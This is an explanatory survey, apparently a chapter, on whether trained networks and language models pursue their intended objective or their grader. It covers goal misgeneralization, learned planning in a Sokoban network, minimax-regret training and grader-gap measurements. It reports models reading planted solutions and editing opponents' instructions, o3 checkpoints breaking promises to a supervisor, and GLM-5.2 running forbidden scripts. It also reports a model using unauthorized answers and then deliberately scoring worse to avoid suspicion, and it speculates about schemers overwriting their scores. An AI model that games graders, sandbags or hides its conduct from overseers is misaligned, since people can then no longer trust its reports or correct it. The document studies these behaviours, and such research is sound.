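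Safeguards can also make it safer to use step sizes above the range in which classical theory guarantees convergence. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) learns step sizes well above this range, because long steps can be faster on the problems of interest. If the objective rises by more than a set factor in one step, the method switches to the default step size for the rest of the run.

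A method that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can still give a poor answer after, for example, 50 steps. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) obtains worst-case guarantees for a finite number of steps by restricting what the network can learn, for instance by holding some settings constant throughout the run. These guarantees also come from mathematical limits on the method rather than from good training results.

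Training results can support a statistical guarantee. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) uses an optimizer's results on sample problems to bound its performance on new ones. Like the PAC guarantees, the bound applies to problems from the same distribution as the samples. The rule with a step size of 1 would minimize $x^2/2$ from any number of sampled starting points but would still diverge on $3x^2/2$.

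## Does a network trained on an objective come to pursue it?

A learned optimizer receives gradients of the function it is supposed to minimize, but most networks trained by reinforcement learning receive much less information about their objective. A network that plays a game takes the screen as input. The objective exists only in the program that computes the reward, and the reward affects the network only by changing its weights. Even if that program computes $U$ exactly, the network can learn to choose its actions by a different criterion that earned the same reward in training.

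### Two objectives, one training run

Suppose two objectives, $U$ and $U'$, give the same score to everything that happens during training. Training on either one with the same random numbers produces the same rewards, the same updates and therefore the same network. In a new situation where $U$ and $U'$ conflict, that network can pursue at most one of them, even though the reward was correct for both.

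The reward cannot determine which objective the network pursues. That depends on other features of training, including the network's architecture, its starting weights and which rules are easiest for it to learn.

### Is reward what the network aims at?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) similarly argues that policy-gradient training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Many people had expected a capable trained agent to do so, for instance by seizing control of the button that delivers the reward. An update makes the computations that led to a reward more likely to happen again in similar situations. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The computations active at that moment are mostly about trash and bins, so the updates strengthen those. Learning later what the button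 does gives the robot no new reason to press it, because its choices still come from computations about trash. It may even have a reason not to press it, since doing so would change its weights and might make it stop collecting trash.

The essay answers two objections. The first is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximizes reward. Those proofs assume that the agent explores everything, including actions that would destroy it, which no real agent does. The second is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want reward. But training selects equally for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward, such as the doors' red colour in Hubinger and colleagues' example. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly care about other things.

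A robot that cares about trash rather than its reward may be what its designers wanted. In the point problem, a policy that compares distances pursues $U$, while one that would choose to overwrite the file containing its score pursues the reward signal. Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that training produces the second policy, but it doesn't show that training produces the first.

Critics replied that when the action that earns the most reward differs from the one that completes the task, an agent that seeks reward will score higher than one that tries to complete the task, so gradient training should gradually favour the reward-seeking agent. This argument is strong when people give the rewards, because what they reward nearly always differs a little from the task. It is weaker for a formal objective with an exact verifier, which rewards both kinds of agent equally.

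Researchers also disagree about which algorithms the argument covers. Turner's essay addressed methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepted that an agent defined as a reward maximizer, such as the theoretical AIXI, would probably optimize reward, and suggested that the important factor may be how much of a system's computation is search at run time.

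In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so that there are no thoughts about reward to reinforce. Language models, however, have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. (OpenAI has tested whether language models side with their grader or with another authority, which is a subject of its own.)

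### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of an agent that stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. It was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

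The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It failed to attain the objective on new inputs because it was following a different rule, roughly "go right". The reward was correct in both training and testing, so this isn't a failure of encoding.

An agent like this still collects some coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

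Langosco and colleagues also tested the system's critic, which estimates future reward and helps compute the training updates. A separate part, the actor, chooses the moves. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimate. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. They then let the agent pass through the wall. If the actor had followed the critic's estimate, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it kept moving right in all 114 cases. The same training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, one in the actor and one in the critic.

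Two of their other tasks produced different substitutes:

- **Colour.** They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, out of 102 cases.
- **A means to the goal.** They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in the on-screen display of what it was carrying.

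They expect training to favour a substitute that is easier to recognize than the real goal or that the agent encounters more often. Keys are one such substitute because the agent picks them up more often than it earns a reward.

More varied training helped a lot. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In the maze with cheese, though, agents kept relying on location instead of the cheese itself until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

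Saying that the agent "pursues" the right-hand end is an interpretation of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable a path is for an agent heading towards some goal and for a device that reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules. They tried it on scripted paths in a grid, where it gave goal-seeking a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and about 0.07 for paths that wandered until they hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

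Even a clear result on this test would not show that the agent compares options internally, because "move right and jump over obstacles" could be little more than a reflex. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, which requires an internal search.

### A network that plans

Better evidence of an internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

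The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It has 1.29 million weights and three layers, which run three times before each move. Its designers did not give it a model of the game or a search procedure, so any planning it does is learned.

The network does better with more time, which is one sign of planning. Letting it process the opening position six extra times before moving raised its success rate by 4.7%. One probe, a small linear model trained to read information from the network's internal state, predicted which way boxes would move with more than 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead.

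A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether the information it picked up affects the network's moves. They edited the internal state until the probe read a different direction, then checked whether the network pushed the box that way. It did in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously locking the level.

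The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games, and the six extra rounds of processing eliminated about 75% of the early circles. Two extra steps lose 0.2 points and solving the level earns 10, so the steps raise the expected score if they increase the chance of solving the level by more than 2 percentage points.

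At this stage the researchers had found a plan in the network but no sign that the network compared plans. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and they reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and evaluating them.

### How the network chooses a path

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's internal state contains 96 maps of the board, called channels, and 59 of them hold the plan. In a "down" channel for boxes, for example, a high value on a square means that the network will push a box down from there. The plan develops in four ways:

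1. The network marks the start of a path next to each box and the end of one next to each target.
2. Learned weights extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

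So competing paths do coexist for a while, and the channel values determine which one remains. In this respect, the values work like estimates of how good each path is. Since every step carries a penalty of 0.1, an accurate estimate would be lower for a longer path, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values don't depend on path length. The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first.

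They tested this explanation on a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's internal state, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and then chose the long one, which reached the target with the higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The six extra pushes on the long route would lower the reward by 0.6 points, so the network was not choosing the path with the most reward.

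The network does appear to represent plan length in its critic, a separate output that estimates future reward but doesn't choose the moves. The researchers think the critic probably counts the active squares in the plan.

### How strong is the evidence from Sokoban?

Several interventions support the account of planning. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. Directly editing the path channels produced the intended change of move in 88.1% of cases, a little better than the best result with probes.

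The researchers also tested how the network abandons a bad path. On 512 levels, they looked for moments when a path was fading next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9% in the channels for nearer moves, where negative values have other functions too. They also used their account to improve the network. The original network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, and multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25.

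The evidence that the network's criterion differs from the reward is weaker. It consists of the values in the channels and a demonstration on one specially built level, with an internal state that the researchers wrote. The speed at which paths grow could also be counted as part of the criterion, in which case the network does penalize length, and the researchers' edit disrupted its method of doing so. The experiment would still show that this method is only approximate, and that the network doesn't add up the step penalties and correct its choice.

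Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizer agents exist, and that this network's learned values differ from the training reward in a harmless way. Their claim that the network searches internally is well supported, and they found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random starts. How far the network has an objective of its own depends on whether values that spread from targets and walls count as one. They studied only one architecture and one game, and some behaviour remains unexplained, such as why moving an obstacle slightly can change the network's plan.

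This network was trained on an exact reward for 2 billion steps and learned to search, but training did not copy the reward function into the search. In normal play the path that connects first is usually the shortest, so counting steps as well would have added almost no reward, and training put little pressure on the network to do it. The coin agent learned its rule for the same reason, but the difference between its rule and the reward mattered as soon as the coin moved.

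### Rare levels and large regrets

One remedy is to train more on the levels where the objective and the substitute reward different behavior. But nobody may know in advance which levels those are, and if they are rare, failing them barely changes the average score.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise, so it averages $1-\alpha$, or 0.999 if $\alpha=0.001$. Another policy looks for the cheese wherever it is but gets lost 1% of the time, so its average is lower, at 0.99. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the corner policy scores 0 and the other policy still averages 0.99.

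Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score, ranks the two policies the other way round. The corner policy has a regret of 1 on every level with the cheese elsewhere, while the other policy's regret is 0.01 everywhere. If $G(\pi,\ell)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$, minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_\ell\,G(\pi,\ell).$$

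Using the lowest score instead of the largest regret would not work if some mazes have no route to the cheese, because every policy would have the same lowest score, 0. Regret is also 0 for every policy on those mazes, so the largest regret comes from mazes where a better policy would have scored higher.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, July 2025) proves two theorems about this. The first concerns ordinary training, with total rewards between 0 and 1. If the share $\alpha$ of training levels that separate the goal from the substitute is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in training but pursues the substitute perfectly afterwards. Its average loss on the true goal is then more than $\beta C$, where $\beta$ is the share of separating levels after training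 and $C$ is the loss that pursuing the substitute can cause on each of them. Training can therefore end with such a policy, but the theorem does not establish how often it will.

According to the second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score on every possible mix of levels. Because a policy can observe which level it is on, some policy is optimal on every level and so has a maximum regret of 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any average of them.

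The guarantee holds only if the levels used after training belong to the set that training can draw on and the reward is correct on the unusual levels. It is weaker if the policy can't see the whole level, because some regret may then be unavoidable. The theorem also assumes that training finds a policy close to the optimum. Like the PAC guarantees, the result concerns how well the policy scores, not whether it pursues the objective.

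### Where minimax-regret training still failed

In practice, an adversary (a program that selects training levels) estimates the current policy's regret on many levels and favours those with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one adversary that replays high-regret levels it has already sampled and another that also makes small random changes to them. They tested each adversary with two ways of estimating a level's best possible score. One takes the highest score achieved on the level so far, and the other computes the true maximum with an algorithm written for the game.

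They compared these methods with ordinary training on three maze games, with $\alpha$ between 0.001% and 10%. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and "go to the dish" was the substitute. The third used keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in the first and third games and about 1% in the second. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner game. The level-editing adversary, when given the true maximum, worked in all three games at every nonzero $\alpha$ they tried.

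The weaker versions failed when separating levels were very rare, because the adversary rarely had one to choose. With no separating levels, neither adversary could help, because the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the second adversary prevented the failure even at $\alpha=0$.

The worst result came from the keys game, where the adversary that edits levels did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the maximum score from past attempts. Chests are scarce in that game's separating levels, so the policy rarely scored high there by chance. This made the estimated maximum, and therefore the estimated regret, too low, so the adversary chose other levels.

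Formal objectives make one of the theorem's conditions easier to meet, since an exact verifier is also correct on rare and strange inputs. But they can make regret very hard to estimate, because the maximum may be unknown. In the point problem, the rule "use a square grid" first fails at 49 points. If the grid were the best known arrangement of 49 points, its estimated regret would be zero, and the adversary would pass over the one case that could correct the rule.

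## Do large language models pursue the objective or the grader?

The coin agent could not have tried to satisfy its grader, because the game's images gave no sign that a grader existed. A large language model is trained on text about graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so the goals it could learn during reinforcement learning include scoring well as well as solving the problem.

### Four explanations for a passing program

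Suppose a model submits a program that passes every test. It may have tried to write what the user asked for. It may have repeated a trick that earned rewards before, such as marking difficult tests so that the testing software skips them, which it can do without reasoning about rewards. It may have worked out what the grader checks and written code to satisfy those checks. Or it may have passed the tests because a good score serves some other aim, such as keeping its weights from changing.

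*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, describes an output's effect on the score, whatever the model's reason for producing it. A model can hack from habit without reward-seeking, and reward-seeking may never lead to hacking if the grader is good. The definition also allows reward-seeking to vary by context, so a model might reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

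The definition covers both a model that wants reward for its own sake and a model that wants it as a means to something else, since both follow the grader while it has power over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls the second kind a schemer and suggests an "honest test" to tell the two apart. The developers give the model real control over its own training in an isolated container and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. A schemer has a reason to behave well, because the developers might not deploy it otherwise. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against bad results could teach it to disbelieve such offers.

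### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Some models write openly about their graders. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match its final action. So Højmark and colleagues tested whether changing the belief changes the behaviour, much as stretching the square in the point problem tests whether a system moves its points.

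Researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks written as though a false claim were true. They chose this over the simpler method of putting the claim in the prompt because the model might not believe a prompt, or might recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. In one trial, a model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward it.

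Each measurement uses two copies of the same model. The first copy trains on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer for-loops. The second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both then write code for the same tasks. Their blog post on this work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

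$$\text{grader gap}=p_1-p_2 .$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions instead of for-loops, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the users has a gap of −100. If the documents make no difference, the gap is 0.

The contrast is necessary because a single belief about graders can change a model's behaviour even if the model isn't seeking reward. Suppose a model learns only that graders reward list comprehensions, and then writes more of them. It may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them too, or exposure to the documents may have made it more likely to use them. In the contrastive version, the documents state that users want the opposite, which makes the inference about users much less plausible. Both copies also train on text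 about both features, so any general increase in either feature mostly cancels in the subtraction.

### The grader's influence grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3 with no safety training. They measured three harmless features of coding style on 14 coding evaluations, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The average shift towards the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the shift changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to anyone the documents mentioned.

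They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot complete the task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
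|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Documents saying that the grader rewarded completion left this rate almost unchanged, while documents saying that it rewarded honesty reduced the rate to nearly zero, even though in that version the leadership wanted the task done. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking substantially, probably because they all mentioned honesty. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also showed a small gap between the two sets' effects at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

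To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they knew in advance. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter.

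This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more responsive to its grader, but the same may not be true of other models. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This is consistent with Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, on which two versions of Olmo 3 had taken no shortcuts. One guess is that Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to teach it much about graders.

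Evidence from other companies is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader and still ignore its preferences.

### How training spreads a trait that it does not reward

No one at OpenAI set out to reward attention to graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. Let $s$ measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level $T$ is

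$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb E[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if the update favours outputs that have the trait. Updates favour outputs with high rewards, so a trait usually spreads if it is more common in those outputs. The last term, transmission, accounts for changes in how much of the trait the same output has. It is zero for any trait that can be read off the text, but it can matter for a trait measured inside the network, because an update can change the internal activity behind the same words.

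Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. An update makes every correct answer 10% more likely and incorrect answers proportionally less likely. The share of answers that mention the grader then rises from 20% to about 20.6%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. Repeated updates would increase the share further. If both groups of answers were equally accurate, the share would stay at 20%.

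Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were correct varied across runs from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The covariance, summed over the updates, closely matched the measured change.

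The verifier in this experiment encoded the objective perfectly, so the result is a language-model counterpart of the coin agent. The model also failed to maximize the reward, since following a suggestion that is right half the time scores 50% and doing the sum correctly scores 100%. Agreeing was probably much easier for such a small model to learn than arithmetic.

The equation holds exactly for any update, but computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can only account for a change that has already happened. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related idea to predict how a behaviour will change, based on how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much of an advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, the predicted rate of increase is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts, which is largest when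 half of the attempts pass and zero when all or none do. After the developers fitted the formula's one constant on a single run, its predictions for the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If a verifier is exact, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model's reasoning was about the user or the grader. Selection can then favour reward-seeking only if it produces correct answers more often.

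The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore when thinking about the grader might help. In each environment (a type of training task), the AI attempts the task either by reasoning about reward or by using a local approach specific to that environment. Training makes the approach that earns more reward more common, and each approach improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the dominant approach if it starts out more successful and the local approach doesn't catch up too quickly, or if reward-seeking improves much faster.

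With many environments, whether reward-seeking beats local tricks depends mainly on how well practice transfers between environments. Suppose practice at reasoning about graders in one environment helps 5% as much in every other. With 100 environments, each gets its own practice plus 5% of the practice in the other 99, or 5.95 times what it would get alone. A trick that works in only one environment gets no such help. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if there were more environments. The number of environments needed rose roughly as a power law as the starting frequency of reward-seeking fell.

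This depends on assumptions that nobody has measured in a real training run. One is that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. Another is that improvement on attempts that don't involve reasoning about reward doesn't carry over to attempts that do, which the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of reading the instructions carefully and following them, so varied training could also favour faithful pursuit of the task.

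Still, reward-seeking differs from the coin agent's mistake. Moving the coin in a few training levels exposed the rule "go right" because following it then lost points. Adding new environments doesn't expose the rule "do what the grader rewards" in this way, because a grader scores every environment. Højmark and colleagues conclude that broader training, the usual remedy for a bad proxy, may not fix reward-seeking.

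*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the pressures that make a trait more common as quantities that researchers can estimate and compare. The team tested it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

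*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines selection with priors, meaning how likely each pattern was to arise in the first place. With an exact verifier, the priors may determine which pattern training produces. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training can amplify a habit the model already had even if the alternative earns the same reward. For example, if a model starts out thinking about users in 90% of its attempts, that approach gets nine times as much practice as the alternative and may become more successful.

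### How often do current models use a planted exploit?

Researchers usually detect reward hacking by having people or language models read a system's work, but both can miss it. Another method is to plant an exploit and automatically record whether the system uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) uses this method in 21 text games. The model could explore a small file system, which contained the solution in some games and the game's source code, with a bug, in others. In two-player games, the model could read or edit its opponent's instructions. The table gives the share of three-game runs in which each model used an exploit, and the last column averages all four kinds of exploit.

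| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 28.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11% | 44% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 10.0% |
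| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% |

In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and logged every access to those files. They also varied the instructions, from no warning at all to an explicit ban on reading the folder:

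| Model | No warning | "Avoid" any hacking vulnerability | "Avoid" an information leak | No access to solutions or tests | No reading of "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

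The second column is the most realistic, because a developer can tell a model not to cheat but can't describe an exploit that nobody has found yet. All these rates are lower bounds on hacking, since the log records only the planted exploits.

These rates measure hacking, which is not always reward-seeking. In one task, Claude Opus 5, which had not been given a warning, read the tests, found a complete solution in them and copied its exact behaviour. It disclosed this to the user in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. A model trying to deceive its grader would be unlikely to do that. GLM-5.2's behaviour is harder to excuse. After being explicitly told not to read the folder, it ran the scripts there and reasoned that the instruction only prohibited reading them.

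If hacking came from one general drive to score well, models that hack often on one benchmark should hack often on others. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of the models on two existing benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by tailoring its code to the tests. All four models hacked between 78% and 100% of the time there, but none hacked more than 2% of the time on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four with the planted folder but least often on ImpossibleBench. These results look more like a collection of habits than a single goal, although a reward-seeker's hacking rate could also vary if it had different beliefs about each grader.

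In the text games, telling a model that it would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing had little effect on how often it hacked, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under this pressure. A strong reward-seeker that believed the message should have hacked more. Task difficulty had a much larger effect. In both benchmarks, models hacked more often on harder tasks, where an honest attempt is less likely to succeed.

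### Would a reward-seeker be faithful to an exact grader?

Suppose a reward-seeking model writes proofs that a sound Lean kernel checks against the right theorem. Encoding then holds, and attainment can be as good as for a model whose objective is to prove the theorem.

It is more doubtful that the model pursues $U$. The model chooses its proof because it believes the grader will reward it, and the grader happens to compute $U$. If the model came to believe, wrongly, that the grader now accepted proofs with gaps, it would start leaving gaps, whereas a system that pursued $U$ would keep writing complete proofs. So the reward-seeker optimizes $U$ only while its beliefs about the grader are accurate and it expects its proofs to be graded.

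An exact verifier protects only the calculation of the score. The score could still be changed before it reaches the program that updates the weights. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a reward-seeker that finds a bug allowing it to overwrite the score, and would use the bug even if its work failed the tests.

When no grading takes place, the definition of reward-seeking doesn't determine what the model will do. Højmark and colleagues warn that even a model with a perfect grader could misbehave there, because its behaviour has no grade to track. Redwood Research considers the outcome ambiguous. The model may behave as though it is still in training, since it can't rule that out, or the developers may continue to train it while people use it. *Physics of RL* suggests that the model might act on what a good grader would reward if there were one, and behave perfectly well.

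Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a worse possibility, in which seeking reward makes no sense to a model in deployment, and the model reflects on its aims and adopts a more ambitious goal. If this happened to a single copy, the new goal could spread to others through shared memory or further training. This is speculation about future systems, but it shows why an exact grader is not enough for work that nobody will grade. For example, a model that learned to write verified programs might then advise an engineer on which parts of a system are worth verifying. The engineer could not tell from the verifier's record whether the advice was sincere.

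### Strong models usually do the task

Strong models still mostly solve the problems people give them. When given a general instruction not to hack, four of the five models in the August benchmark left the planted files alone in at least 75% of tasks, and three in more than 80%. When the instruction named the solution and test files, all five left them alone at least 93% of the time. The o3 checkpoints that broke their promises had received no safety training, so they don't show how often the released model would do the same.

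When a sound verifier checks every output, the success rate is what matters. But a high success rate is weak evidence that a model is pursuing the objective, because a reward-seeker or a schemer would also solve most tasks when that is the best way to score. Leaving an available exploit alone is better evidence, since using it would have raised the score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol decided to treat the private test data "as genuinely held out", although it had not been asked to do so for that particular file.

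A model may also show restraint because it suspects that someone is watching. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Training can also aim at better motives directly. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and found improvements across more than 50 alignment benchmarks. Encouragingly, the improvement extended beyond the training tasks. But a grader scores those benchmarks too, so a model that had learned to recognize what alignment graders reward would also improve on them. Measuring the grader gap before and after this training would help show whether the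 model had acquired better motives or had only learned what graders reward.

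## Could a system be built that takes the objective as an input?

Even an exact reward doesn't settle what a trained model will pursue. Another approach is to write $U$ as ordinary code, separate from the trained parts, and have the system run this code whenever it has to choose. The trained parts may propose options or estimate their consequences, but the code determines which result is better. In the point problem, stretching the square would then mean editing one line, with no retraining.

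### AIXI

The purest version of this design is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At every step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a number, the reward. It doesn't know how the environment works, so it considers every computer program that might be producing what it receives. It chooses an action in four steps:

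1. Keep every program that, given the past actions, would have produced exactly the past observations and rewards.
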